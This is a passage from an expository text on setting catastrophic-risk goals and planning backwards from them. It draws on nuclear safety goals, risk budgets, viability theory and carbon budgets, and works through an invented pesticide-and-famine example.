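But the government still has to either approve or reject a system. If it approves everything that scores 0.5 or more, it has brought back the sharp limit at 1 in 100,000. Degrees are more useful earlier, when planners compare several systems and want to know which ones come close to the goal.

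The scale also works badly for countries far from the goal. Cutting the yearly chance of famine from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 leaves the score at zero. Cutting it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raises the score from zero to one, yet the first cut prevents about ninety times as many famines on average. This scoring fits Jablonowski's view that partial precaution counts for little, but it would be a poor guide to what a country at 1 in 100 should do next. Such a country can use the scale to choose its goal, but it needs another way to measure progress.

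### The American nuclear safety goals

The NRC compared reactors with the other risks in people's lives instead of with nature. For its first decades, American reactor regulation had no numerical standard for how safe was safe enough. Engineers imagined bad accidents and designed plants to guard against them. There was no method for estimating a plant's overall risk until 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended numerical goals. The Commission began testing a version in 1983 and adopted its final policy in 1986.

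That policy has two general goals. Nuclear plants should bring no significant additional risk to the life and health of any individual. Their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. The NRC supported these goals with more specific targets, some of which it settled only later:

| What the target limits | Level |
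|---|---|
| Prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within one mile of the plant | 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents |
| Death from cancer caused by the plant, for people within ten miles | 0.1 per cent of the cancer death risk from all other causes |
| Large release of radioactive material | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year |
| Severe damage to the reactor core | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
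| Failure of the containment building once the core is damaged | No more than 1 in 10 |

For example, if other accidents promptly killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, the reactor could add up to a 1 in 2 million chance of prompt death per year. The comparison includes car crashes and other human-made dangers, so it is not a natural background level in Jablonowski's sense. If roads and workplaces became twice as safe, the nuclear target would also become twice as strict, even if reactors had not changed. The Commission chose a share low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry, but it did not claim that a plant above 0.1 per cent was necessarily a significant danger.

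The targets for the plant give engineers something to design for, but they do not follow exactly from the health targets. A 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage and a 1 in 10 chance of containment failure multiply to 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the 1 in 1,000,000 figure for a large release. As the NRC recounts, its staff tried for years to define a large release. In 1993 they concluded that any definition combined with the 1 in 1,000,000 figure would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health targets, and they gave up. Anyone who turns a broad risk goal into technical targets can likewise end up planning for a goal much stricter or much weaker than the one people agreed on.

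The goals are also limited to deaths. In 1980 the advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer but proposed no limits, because it had no sound basis for setting them. The 1986 policy also has no target for contaminated land. After an accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011, a country could meet the targets for prompt deaths and still have to evacuate whole towns for years.

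The Commission never made these figures conditions for a licence. In 1990 it reported that a sample of plants did better than the health targets required, but it considered the risk estimates too uncertain to use as licensing standards. It used the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough. The goals also help the staff decide which safety improvements to require of existing plants. A change that lowers the yearly chance of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 clearly counts as substantial, and the staff then ask whether it is worth the cost.

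This is still roughly their position in 2026, after the NRC issued Part 53, its new licensing rules covering advanced reactors. While revising the draft, the NRC deleted a paragraph that would have put the numbers from the health targets into the rules, because the safety goals apply to reactors in general and not to individual plants. Applicants instead propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The NRC told critics that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

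*Part 53*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, criticizes the final rules for referring to the health targets without adopting them, so that applicants gain flexibility but do not know what they have to achieve. Leaving the number out may be reasonable for a regulator with many overlapping rules, but a planner who works backwards needs a number as the end-point to work back from.

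### A yearly risk over a century

Small yearly risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe is $p$ in each period and does not depend on what happened before, the chance of at least one catastrophe in $n$ periods is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The term $(1-p)^n$ is the chance of getting through all $n$ periods safely. For the country with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, this chance is roughly 90 per cent over a century, so the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent.

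The formula also works in reverse. If people want to keep the risk for the whole century below 1 per cent, the yearly risk has to satisfy

$$p \le 1 - 0.99^{1/100} \approx 0.01\%.$$

The country's goal is a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. A citizen who would accept "a 1 per cent risk of famine" might mean per year, per lifetime or per century. A government that guessed wrong could choose a goal a hundred times too lax.

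The period a risk limit covers can be measured in units of activity, such as flight hours, instead of calendar time, but the total risk per year then rises with the amount of activity. Motet (2017) cites a typical safety threshold of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year with aircraft that just meet it, the chance of at least one such failure is about 5 per cent a year. If traffic doubles, the chance rises to about 10 per cent, although every aircraft is as safe as before. Similarly, a hundred reactors running for forty years make 4,000 reactor-years, and if the risk of severe core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident is about 33 per cent. Limits per flight hour or per reactor-year are convenient for engineers, but a society that fears the catastrophe itself also needs a limit on the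 total risk.

The simple formula applies only when the risk is constant. If it changes, planners multiply together each year's chance of escape. Suppose the country runs a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent for 25 years while farmers change over, then 0.01 per cent for the next 75. It meets its goal for 2050, but its risk over the whole century is about 3.2 per cent, with more than three-quarters of that from the first 25 years. Setting a target date therefore doesn't limit the risk people face before that date.

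### Is nature a good standard?

Natural dangers can be terrible. Smallpox was natural, and nobody thinks doctors should have aimed to keep it at its natural rate. In the country with the pesticide, pests might have ruined the harvest once every 200 years before anyone sprayed. If that is the natural background level for famine, it is fifty times the government's goal, and a government that aimed for the natural level would have to relax its plans.

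Jablonowski could answer that his criterion is meant for catastrophes from which those affected never recover. The country recovered from its old famines, but it could not recover from permanently losing its soil. Soils are rarely destroyed all at once without human involvement, so the natural level of that risk is a strict goal. This is a good answer, but it does not support the claim that background risk is the best people can hope for, since full grain stores can bring a country's risk below the natural level. The natural level is more convincing as a limit on the danger people may add than as a target for the danger they should leave in place.

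Even as a limit on added danger, the natural level of risk is hard to apply when an activity adds one risk and removes another. The pesticide protected people from pests for thirty years while it damaged the soil. The OECD raises this problem for the energy transition. If a new technology would help against climate change, restricting it as a precaution may increase a catastrophic risk, so regulators first have to work out which choice is the precautionary one. Comparing each activity separately with nature would miss this tradeoff, so the planners would have to compare the total risk with and without the activity.

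The background level is also hard to estimate. For human extinction, we can learn something from how long our species has survived. If natural causes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 100,000 it would be about 14 per cent, and at 1 in a million about 82 per cent. So the natural risk is probably well below 1 in 10,000 a year. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because only a species that has survived can do the calculation.

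Most other catastrophes leave no such record. Few people alive have seen farming without fertiliser, trade or modern seeds, so an estimate of the famine risk without the pesticide depends on which other human activities the planners also remove. Fuzzy criteria help when uncertainty is moderate, because a planner needs only the right order of magnitude. But if experts put the natural risk anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, they do not know where the scale should begin and end, and fuzzy criteria cannot help because they only grade risks between those two ends.

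### Fixed limits and cost-benefit analysis

The country's government could meet a strict risk limit and still save fewer lives than it could have. Suppose a famine would kill 10 million people, and a new programme would cut its yearly chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. On average, the programme would save 90 lives a year. The same money spent on clean water would save 5,000. If the government has promised to reach 1 in a million, it pays for the famine programme, and about 4,900 more people die in an average year than if it had paid for clean water.

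Cost-benefit analysis would reveal this. Analysts estimate how much harm each measure prevents, put a value on it, and recommend the measure if the value exceeds the cost. Someone who still prefers the famine programme may say that a famine would destroy the country as well as kill its people. That could well be right, but the calculation shows that the famine would have to count as more than fifty times as bad as the deaths it causes to justify the programme. A fixed limit hides this judgement in a number that may look purely scientific.

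Limits can be too weak as well as too strict. Once a plant is just inside a limit, its operator has no further reason to improve, even if a cheap change would halve the remaining risk. This is the best argument for the British principle of reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a further measure unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk it removes. The Open University describes some risks as manifestly unacceptable and others as negligible, and says most of the debate is about the grey area in between. In that area, the principle gives operators a reason to keep improving without requiring impracticable measures.

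The reactor committee's 1980 proposal combined all of this. For each risk, it set an upper limit that no plant could exceed and a lower level to aim for. For delayed cancer deaths, the limit was 10 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large plant generates in a year, and the goal was fewer than 2. Coal pollution killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for the same output. A plant that met these rules would still have to make improvements that cost up to $1 million per delayed cancer death averted, or $5 million per early death. The committee gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. It also recognised that a country can spend so much on safety that the economic damage creates new risks.

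Yet the same committee worried in 1986 that cost-benefit analysis would become the main factor in safety decisions instead of one consideration among several. For catastrophes this worry is justified, because the result depends on a probability that nobody knows well and on the value of something irreplaceable. A small change in either can reverse the recommendation, so an analyst who wants a reactor or a pesticide approved can easily find figures that justify approval.

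It is hard to keep the limit while allowing sensible exceptions when it becomes too expensive. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle, which illustrate how difficult it is to reconcile precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Using a fuzzy scale does not seem to remove the difficulty, because someone who accepts a slightly lower score to save money is making such a trade-off.

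American radiation regulators are having a version of this argument now. For fifty years, facilities have had to keep doses within limits and, below those limits, "as low as reasonably achievable." McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the NRC proposed in July 2026 to keep the limits but drop the duty to go lower, and expected to finish the new rules within months. Facilities would instead have to take more protective measures as doses approached the limits. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that designers were aiming at a "moving target" because people disagree about what is reasonable (American Nuclear Society, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026).

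The proposal treats doses below the limits as carrying some risk. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC considered a sharp threshold below which radiation is safe, found that the evidence did not support one, and kept the model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), the physicist Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists agrees with the agency on the science but objects that workers and the public could receive higher doses just to save the industry money.

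If every reduction in dose prevents some cancers, a limit is only the point where the regulator stops requiring reductions. Nieh is right that an undefined "reasonable" invites arbitrary enforcement, but a regulator can define it. In 1983 the NRC tried a guideline of $1,000 for each person-rem avoided. Person-rem measure the total radiation dose across everyone exposed. Publishing such a price would seem to address much of his complaint while keeping the duty to reduce doses further.

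Backcasting, though, cannot use "as low as reasonably practicable" as its goal. What is practicable in 2050 depends on what people develop before then, which the plan is supposed to decide. Planners need a fixed limit to work back from, and they can use cost-benefit analysis to choose between ways of reaching it and to decide whether to go further. They should also use it to test the limit before committing to it, as long as they count the costs of measures that start early. The cost of a sudden ban on the pesticide is a poor guide to the cost of a goal that farmers have 25 years to meet.

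### Who may set the goal

The reactor committee described choosing its safety criteria as a mainly social and political task. Engineers can estimate that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether people living nearby should accept that risk. Parliaments approved the Dutch flood standards and Vision Zero, Sweden's aim of ending road deaths, whereas companies that develop frontier AI have largely set their own risk tolerances.

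The people who benefit from a risk are often not the people who bear it. In the pesticide example, large farms earn more from spraying and city families get cheaper bread, but the people who will depend on the soil in 2080 have no say. If the farms set the goal, they will probably accept too much risk. Public consultation helps only partly. The NRC gave the public 45 days to comment on its radiation proposal, but the Commission still decides.

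The best argument for Jablonowski's natural background criterion is probably that it weakens objections about consent. If an activity leaves other people no worse off than nature would, they have less reason to complain that nobody asked them. This includes future generations, who cannot consent. The argument does not assume that nature is benign.

But the people harmed by a strict goal may not have chosen it either. If farmers stop spraying and bread becomes more expensive, poor families suffer most, and some of them might prefer a slightly higher risk to their children going hungry this year. A fair process would have to include them as well as those the famine might kill, and it may lead to a public subsidy for bread instead of a weaker goal.

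## Calculating backwards from the goal: risk budgets, permitted paths and latest starting dates

Planners have to calculate backwards from a goal of limiting the risk of famine to 1 in 10,000 a year to tell a harbour master how reliable the grain port must be, or a plant breeder when to start work. They divide the permitted risk among the possible causes of famine, identify the situations from which the goal can still be reached, and work out the latest date each measure can start. The figures for the country with the pesticide are again invented.

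### Dividing a risk budget

A risk budget treats the goal as a total to share out. Suppose the planners list ten possible causes of famine and let each contribute 1 in 100,000 a year. If $p_i$ is the yearly chance of a famine from cause $i$, then

$$P(\text{famine}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_{10} = \frac{10}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

The sum is an upper limit even when the causes are connected, because adding the chances double-counts any year with two causes. The shares don't have to be equal. If drought is hard to guard against and fires in grain stores are easy to prevent, planners can give drought a larger share than fires.

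One of the ten causes is a crop disease. A dangerous new strain appears about once in ten years, and it would lead to famine if nobody could replace the lost harvest. The country has two safeguards, a national grain reserve and contracts for emergency imports, and each fails once in every 100 times that people need it. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of famine from the disease is

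$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{100{,}000},$$

which just meets its share of the budget.

Now suppose the reserve stands next to the port where the imports arrive, so that one flood could cut off both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to include it is to assume that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures disables the other one too. If that share is 5 per cent, the yearly chance becomes

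$$0.1 \times \left[\,0.05 \times 0.01 + (0.95 \times 0.01)^2\,\right] \approx \frac{5.9}{100{,}000}.$$

Inside the brackets, $0.05 \times 0.01$ is the chance that a single event disables both safeguards, and the squared term is the chance that both fail independently at the same time. The disease now contributes about six times its share. Even if the other nine causes stay within their shares, the country's total risk is about 1.5 in 10,000.

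The planners could respond in several ways:

| Change | Yearly chance of famine from the disease, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Add a third safeguard at the same port | 5.0 |
| Make each safeguard twice as reliable | 2.7 |
| Move the reserve inland, so that only 0.5 per cent of failures affect both | 1.5 |
| Move the reserve inland and make each safeguard twice as reliable | 0.5 |

A third safeguard at the port achieves very little because the same flood would disable it. Moving the reserve helps more than making everything at the port twice as reliable, but it takes both changes to bring the risk from the disease back within its share of the budget.

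It is hard to find out how often safeguards fail together. In this example, the two fail together about once in 1,700 attempts. If officials tested them together every month for fifty years, they would have about a 70 per cent chance of never seeing a joint failure, and might conclude that the safeguards were independent. They would learn more from looking for what the safeguards share, such as a port, a power supply or a supervisor.

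Drills can also mislead officials because the emergency itself may weaken a safeguard. A disease that ruins this country's harvest may also ruin its neighbours' harvests, leaving them no grain to sell. If imports fail in 1 disease year out of 10, instead of 1 in 100, the disease alone produces a yearly famine risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the whole national risk budget, even when the reserve is far from the port. Planners therefore need to know how likely each safeguard is to fail when the disease has struck, which they can't learn from tests in ordinary years.

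The budget also fails if the list of causes is incomplete. The British 60 per cent target left out international aviation and shipping, which were among the fastest-growing sources of emissions. Mander and colleagues explain that countries had not agreed how to assign these emissions to particular nations, and no national inventory included them. Government analysts expected aviation alone to add between 14 and 21 million tonnes of carbon a year by 2050, but left it out of their modelling and made no estimate for shipping. Causes that fall between two authorities are also easy to omit. In the country with the pesticide, the agriculture ministry might cover crop disease and the transport ministry might cover the port, with nobody responsible for a flood that turns a bad harvest into a famine.

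Planners can reserve part of the risk budget for unlisted causes. If they hold back a fifth, each of the ten listed causes gets 8 in a million instead of 10. The size of this reserve is a guess, but planners who divide the whole budget among the listed causes are assuming that the list is complete.

### Finding the permitted paths

A risk budget describes a single year. A food system for 2050 could meet every part of its budget on paper and still be impossible to reach from where the country is now. To find out whether it can be reached, planners need to know which present situations leave at least one permitted path, a sequence of actions that reaches the goal without ever crossing the stated limits.

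Suppose they score the soil from 0 to 10 and classify the farmers' dependence on the pesticide as high, medium or low. Over a decade, the soil loses 3 points under high dependence, 2 under medium and none under low. Farmers can reduce their dependence by at most one level per decade. If the score ever falls below 4, the organisms in the soil die out for good. The goal is low dependence in 2050, with a soil score of at least 4.

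The planners start with 2050 and step back a decade at a time. A country with medium dependence in 2040 can reach low dependence by 2050 but will lose 2 points on the way, so it needs a score of at least 6. A country that still has high dependence in 2040 can only get down to medium, so it has already missed the goal. In 2030, a country with high dependence will lose 3 points before 2040 and has to arrive there with medium dependence and at least 6 points. It therefore needs 9. The lowest soil scores from which the country can still succeed are:

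| Dependence on the pesticide | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | Too late | Too late |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | Too late |
| Low | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a country has high dependence and a soil score of 8 in 2030, twice the limit of 4. Even if its farmers cut back as fast as they can, the score will fall to 5 in 2040 and 3 in 2050. An official who only checked whether the score was still above 4 would see nothing wrong until the 2040s, when it would be too late to prevent the collapse.

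In symbols, let $K$ be the set of states within the limits, $G$ the part of $K$ that is acceptable at the end date $T$, $U(x)$ the actions available in state $x$, and $f(x,u)$ the state that follows if people take action $u$. The permitted states are then

$$V_T = G, \qquad V_t = \{\,x \in K : f(x,u) \in V_{t+1} \text{ for some } u \in U(x)\,\}.$$

Planners begin with the acceptable final states. For each earlier date, they keep every state that is within the limits and from which some available action leads to a state kept for the next date. They can then find a path by starting from the present state and, at each date, choosing any action that leads to a state in the next set. If the present state is not in the set for today, no permitted path exists, and the planners have to change the goal, the limits or the available actions. For example, a resistant variety that let farmers go from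 high to low dependence in one decade would reduce the score needed in 2030 from 9 to 7.

Climate researchers developed a similar method called tolerable windows. In *The tolerable windows approach*, they begin with guardrails, which are limits that the climate and its effects must not cross. Some are physical, such as the critical thresholds for deep water formation in the North Atlantic, and others are choices, such as a minimum amount of food production per person. They then look for policies that respect all of the guardrails. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) calls this inverse analysis, because it starts with the climate impacts to avoid and works out which ranges of emissions are compatible with avoiding them.

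Guardrails let people limit both changes in ocean currents and family hunger without converting them into the same units, as a cost-benefit analyst would have to. But a policy that barely stays within every guardrail passes just as well as one with plenty of room to spare. If no policy stays within them all, people still have to make the trade-off they had hoped to avoid by deciding which guardrail to relax.

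Viability theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with keeping a changing system within limits. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system within $K$ until the end date:

$$\text{Viab}(K,T) = \{\,x_0 \in K : \text{some } u_0, \ldots, u_{T-1} \text{ keep } x_t \in K \text{ for } t = 0, \ldots, T\,\}.$$

If every state within the limits is acceptable at the end, so that $G = K$, the backward steps above produce exactly this set. If the system must also reach a particular target, mathematicians call the corresponding set a capture basin. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) combines kernels and basins to divide the possible states of a managed system into qualitatively different regions, and calculates their sizes with a standard algorithm.

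Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2017), in *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries*, explain that researchers using tolerable windows work forwards from one given starting state, whereas viability theorists work backwards and cover all starting states. The backward method takes more calculation at first, but it helps when events don't follow the plan. If the soil score in 2040 is 7 instead of the expected 6, planners can look up the new state and see what they can still do.

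Mathias and colleagues applied the method to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the world economy, to find every policy that would keep carbon dioxide in the atmosphere below 550 parts per million until 2100. They described the world with six quantities, including the carbon in the air, the world's capital and the share of emissions that countries avoid, and allowed each quantity 11 values. Every five years from 2010, governments could choose among 121 combinations of investment and emission cuts. That makes about $3 \times 10^{37}$ possible sequences of choices, too many to try one by one. Working backwards takes about 4 billion steps, because it checks each state only once per period, against the states already kept for the next period.

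They found that a world that left its baseline path in 2010 would have to avoid at least 33 per cent of its emissions by 2055. With delayed policies, the minimum rises to 46 per cent. Delay also raises the lowest achievable peak concentration, from 440 parts per million for a start in 2010 to 495 for 2025 and 538 for 2035, which is very close to the limit. The concentration is set to reach 427.7 in 2026, according to *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* by the Global Carbon Project, an international group that tracks emissions.

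The 33 per cent milestone assumes that countries can double the avoided share of emissions every five years, so a government that aimed only for the minimum might have to go from 33 to 66 per cent by 2060. When Mathias and colleagues limited this growth to a fifth every five years, they found that the world would have needed an immediate cut of around 33 per cent in 2010. The permitted paths therefore depend heavily on how fast planners think people can act, which is usually harder to measure than the amount of carbon in the atmosphere.

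The results also assume that nothing disturbs the system. A stricter version of the recursion keeps a state only if some action leads to a permitted next state under every disturbance $w$ that the planners consider plausible:

$$V_t = \{\,x \in K : \text{for some } u \in U(x),\ f(x,u,w) \in V_{t+1} \text{ for all } w\,\}.$$

If the soil might lose one more point per decade than expected, a country with high dependence in 2030 would need a score of 11 on a scale that ends at 10, so no guaranteed path remains.

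That may be stricter than people want, because a risk goal usually allows some chance of failure. Planners can instead calculate the best available chance of success from each state. Let $W_T(x)$ be 1 for acceptable final states and 0 for all others. For each earlier date,

$$W_t(x) = \max_{u \in U(x)} \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u)\, W_{t+1}(x') \qquad \text{for } x \in K,$$

and $W_t(x)$ is 0 outside the limits. Suppose each decade has a 10 per cent chance of costing the soil an extra point. A country with high dependence and a score of 9 in 2030 can't afford to lose any extra points, so its chance of success is $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 81 per cent. With a score of 10, it fails only if both decades go badly, and its chance is 99 per cent.

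The 99 per cent figure assumes that the two bad decades are independent, like the safeguards at the port. If the extra loss happens because scientists have misjudged the soil, it will probably happen in both decades or in neither. The chance of success is then 90 per cent for both scores, and the extra point of soil health gives no protection.

### Finding the latest starting date

For some dangers, the harm depends mainly on a total that builds up over time. Carbon dioxide is the best-known case. Warming roughly follows the total amount emitted, so scientists can estimate how much more people could emit before reaching a given temperature. This amount is the remaining carbon budget, which limits emissions rather than probabilities.

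Let $B$ be the remaining budget, $E$ the present emissions per year and $r$ the largest cut that countries can make each year. Suppose emissions stay at $E$ for $d$ years and then fall by $r$ every year until they reach zero. During the delay, countries emit $Ed$. The decline takes $E/r$ years, and average emissions over that time are $E/2$, so it adds $E^2/(2r)$. To stay within the budget, countries need

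$$Ed + \frac{E^2}{2r} \le B,$$

and dividing by $E$ gives the longest delay they can afford:

$$d = \frac{B}{E} - \frac{E}{2r}.$$

With a budget of 400 billion tonnes, emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year and a maximum yearly cut of 4 billion, action can be delayed by at most $10 - 5 = 5$ years. If nobody acted for ten years, the budget would be gone while emissions were still 40 billion tonnes a year, so a politician who only divided 400 by 40 would overestimate how long the world could wait.

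With a budget of 200, the delay is $5 - 5 = 0$, and cuts have to begin at once. Halving the budget thus removes all the time for delay. Below 200, countries can't stay within the budget at this speed, and they have to cut faster or accept a higher temperature. If they start immediately, the smallest sufficient yearly cut is

$$r = \frac{E^2}{2B}.$$

The real budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C is already below 200 billion tonnes. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project put it at 150 billion, less than four years of emissions at the 43.3 billion projected for 2026. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes for a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C and only 30 billion for an 83 per cent chance. The 130 billion figure appears in IGCC, the yearly update of climate indicators, which counts it from the start of 2026. The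 table applies the two formulas to these figures and assumes yearly emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for all the real budgets.

| Budget, billion tonnes | Affordable delay if countries can cut 4 billion tonnes a year | Yearly cut needed if they start at once, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (invented, with emissions of 40) | 5 years | 2.0 |
| 200 (invented, with emissions of 40) | None | 4.0 |
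| 150 (Global Carbon Project) | Already 1.9 years late | 6.2 |
| 130 (50 per cent chance) | Already 2.4 years late | 7.2 |
| 30 (83 per cent chance) | Already 4.7 years late | 31.2 |

Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* gives a similar figure of 6 billion tonnes a year for stopping warming at around 1.5°C. In 2026, by contrast, total emissions will probably rise by half a billion tonnes.

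These probabilities of success are far lower than people would normally expect of a risk goal. A government that keeps to the 50 per cent budget has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and one that keeps to the 83 per cent budget still has a 17 per cent chance. The country with the pesticide would not accept a plan with those odds of famine. The 83 per cent budget is also less than a quarter of the size of the 50 per cent budget, so most of the apparent time to act under the larger budget comes from accepting a high chance of failure.

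The budget is also uncertain. People emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, yet the estimate for a 50 per cent chance did not fall. According to Climate Change Tracker, human-caused warming had increased less than scientists expected, which largely cancelled out the year's emissions. If the Global Carbon Project's 150 billion tonnes counts from its publication in November, it is nearly 60 billion tonnes higher than what is left of IGCC's estimate. Using the higher figure would make the latest starting date more than a year later.

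Errors in measuring emissions matter much less here. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) explains that scientists raised their estimates of past fossil emissions by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year, mainly because they now think cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than they had assumed. Adding that amount to $E$ would move the date by only about three weeks.

Because the cuts come too late for the budget, most discussion of 1.5°C now concerns paths that exceed the limit temporarily. Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) reported that such a breach was now "inevitable". According to the United Nations figures in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), returning to 1.5°C or below by the end of the century would require greenhouse gas emissions to fall from their 2025 level by 18 per cent by 2030, 45 per cent by 2035 and 69 per cent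 by 2040. Countries' current plans, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by at most 8 per cent by 2030 and 15 per cent by 2035.

Such a path could reach the 2100 goal, but it isn't a permitted path if 1.5°C is also the limit for every earlier year. The difference matters when crossing a limit does lasting damage. If the soil in the pesticide example falls to 3 in 2045, its organisms die out, and a plan to return to 5 by 2060 is useless.

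### When the formula gives the wrong date

The formula assumes that emissions fall in a straight line. Suppose countries instead cut their remaining emissions by 10 per cent each year. Starting from 40 billion tonnes, the first cut is 4 billion under both plans, so they look the same in the first year. Under the percentage plan, later cuts become smaller and emissions never quite reach zero, so the decline uses about 400 billion tonnes instead of 200. With a budget of 400 billion tonnes, countries would have to start cutting immediately instead of being able to wait five years.

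The maximum yearly cut is equally important. A cut of 4 billion tonnes a year would end emissions within ten years. The slow replacement of vehicles in the Dutch transport study suggests that this is too fast. If the decline takes 20 years, $r$ is 2 billion tonnes, and even a budget of 400 billion tonnes leaves no time for delay.

The same arithmetic works approximately for small risks that add up over time. The country with the pesticide has a yearly famine risk of 0.1 per cent and wants less than 1 per cent over the next century. If it can reduce the yearly risk by 0.01 percentage points each year, it seems to be able to wait

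$$\frac{1}{0.1} - \frac{0.1}{2 \times 0.01} = 5 \text{ years}.$$

But no country can bring its risk of famine to zero. If the yearly risk stops falling at the country's goal of 0.01 per cent, the total over the century is about 1.4 per cent even with an immediate start. A yearly risk of 0.01 per cent would use up the century's risk budget by itself, leaving none for the higher risk during the transition. The country would have to choose a stricter goal for 2050 or allow more risk over the century.

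### Chains of tasks with uncertain lead times

The formula gives the date when cuts have to begin, but preparing them takes time. If countries can wait five years and need three to pass laws and build the first plants, their governments have to decide within two. Most measures depend on several such tasks, each with its own lead time.

The earlier plan to start breeding resistant grain by 2040, for use in 2050, allowed only for the breeding. Seed companies also have to test the new variety and get it approved, grow enough seed, and supply farmers as they switch:

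| Task | Lead time | Latest starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Breed the variety | 10 years | 2028 |
| Test and approve it | 3 years | 2038 |
| Grow enough seed | 4 years | 2041 |
| Farmers switch | 5 years | 2045 |

Planners fill in the last column from the bottom. If $\ell_i$ is the lead time of task $i$ and $s_i$ its latest starting date, then

$$s_i = \min_{j \text{ needs } i} s_j - \ell_i,$$

where the minimum covers every task that can't begin until task $i$ has ended. For the final task, the goal date takes the place of the minimum. Tasks can also run side by side. If the country needs new seed stores before anyone can grow enough seed, and building them takes six years, construction has to begin by 2035. The builders could wait seven years longer than the breeders without delaying the goal.

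These dates treat the lead times as certain. Suppose that each is only an average, that the typical error is 3 years for breeding, 1 for testing, 1 for growing seed and 2 for the switch, and that the errors are independent. They then partly cancel out, and the typical error for the whole chain is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.9 \text{ years}.$$

If the total roughly follows a bell curve, a start in 2028 gives only a 50 per cent chance of finishing by 2050, and a start in 2026 gives about 70 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the breeders would have had to begin in 2021. A latest starting date therefore means little unless the planners also state how sure they want to be of finishing on time.

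Delays often share a cause. If the agriculture ministry is short of money, it will breed, test and distribute the variety more slowly than planned. In the extreme case, all the tasks run late together, so the typical errors add up to $3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7$ years for the chain, and the 95 per cent starting date moves back to 2016.

Shared delays have the opposite effect on tasks that run side by side. If the variety, the seed stores and a new farm law each have an 80 per cent chance of being ready in time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all three will be ready is only 51 per cent. If all three depend on one budget, they tend to be on time or late together, and the chance can be as high as 80 per cent. Assuming independence is therefore optimistic for some plans and cautious for others.

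A bell curve also leaves out the possibility that a task never succeeds. If there is a 20 per cent chance that breeding can't produce a resistant variety, no starting date gives the country more than an 80 per cent chance of reaching its goal. A second, independent programme with the same odds would raise that limit to 96 per cent. But if both teams start from the same wild grasses, they may well fail for the same reason.

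## Why avoiding a risk can become more expensive, and when waiting is better

A government that knows the latest date for starting a measure still has to decide whether to start sooner. An early ban on the pesticide would have spared the country its dilemma. But most new pesticides never threaten a country's food supply, and a government that banned every new pesticide in its first year of use would lose a lot of grain unnecessarily.

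### How people come to depend on a technology

Lock-in, the growing dependence that makes a technology costly to abandon, often starts with equipment. Suppose farmers buy five sprayers a year and each lasts 20 years. A ban after one year makes five nearly new sprayers worthless. After 20 years, farmers own 100 sprayers that are on average half worn out, so a ban destroys about as much value as 50 new sprayers hold. The loss then stops growing, because old sprayers wear out as fast as farmers buy new ones. Equipment alone therefore doesn't explain why a ban is harder after 30 years than after 20.

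Investing in one option can also use up the money that an alternative needs. Money spent on power stations, for example, is not available for insulation. Lovins estimated that new plants under the American energy programme for 1976 to 1985 would take about three-quarters of the country's net private investment, whereas energy had recently taken only a quarter.

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. In an invented example, half of a country's farmers live in the hills, where crop rotation is worth 10 to them and spraying 8. The other half live on the plains, where rotation is worth 8 and spraying 10. Each farm that has already chosen a method adds 0.1 to that method's value for the next farmer, because dealers stock more supplies and more neighbours can give advice.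 The farmers choose one after another, in random order. Once spraying is more than 20 farms ahead, even hill farmers do better by spraying, so everybody chooses it from then on. Rotation could have won in the same way if more hill farmers had happened to choose early.

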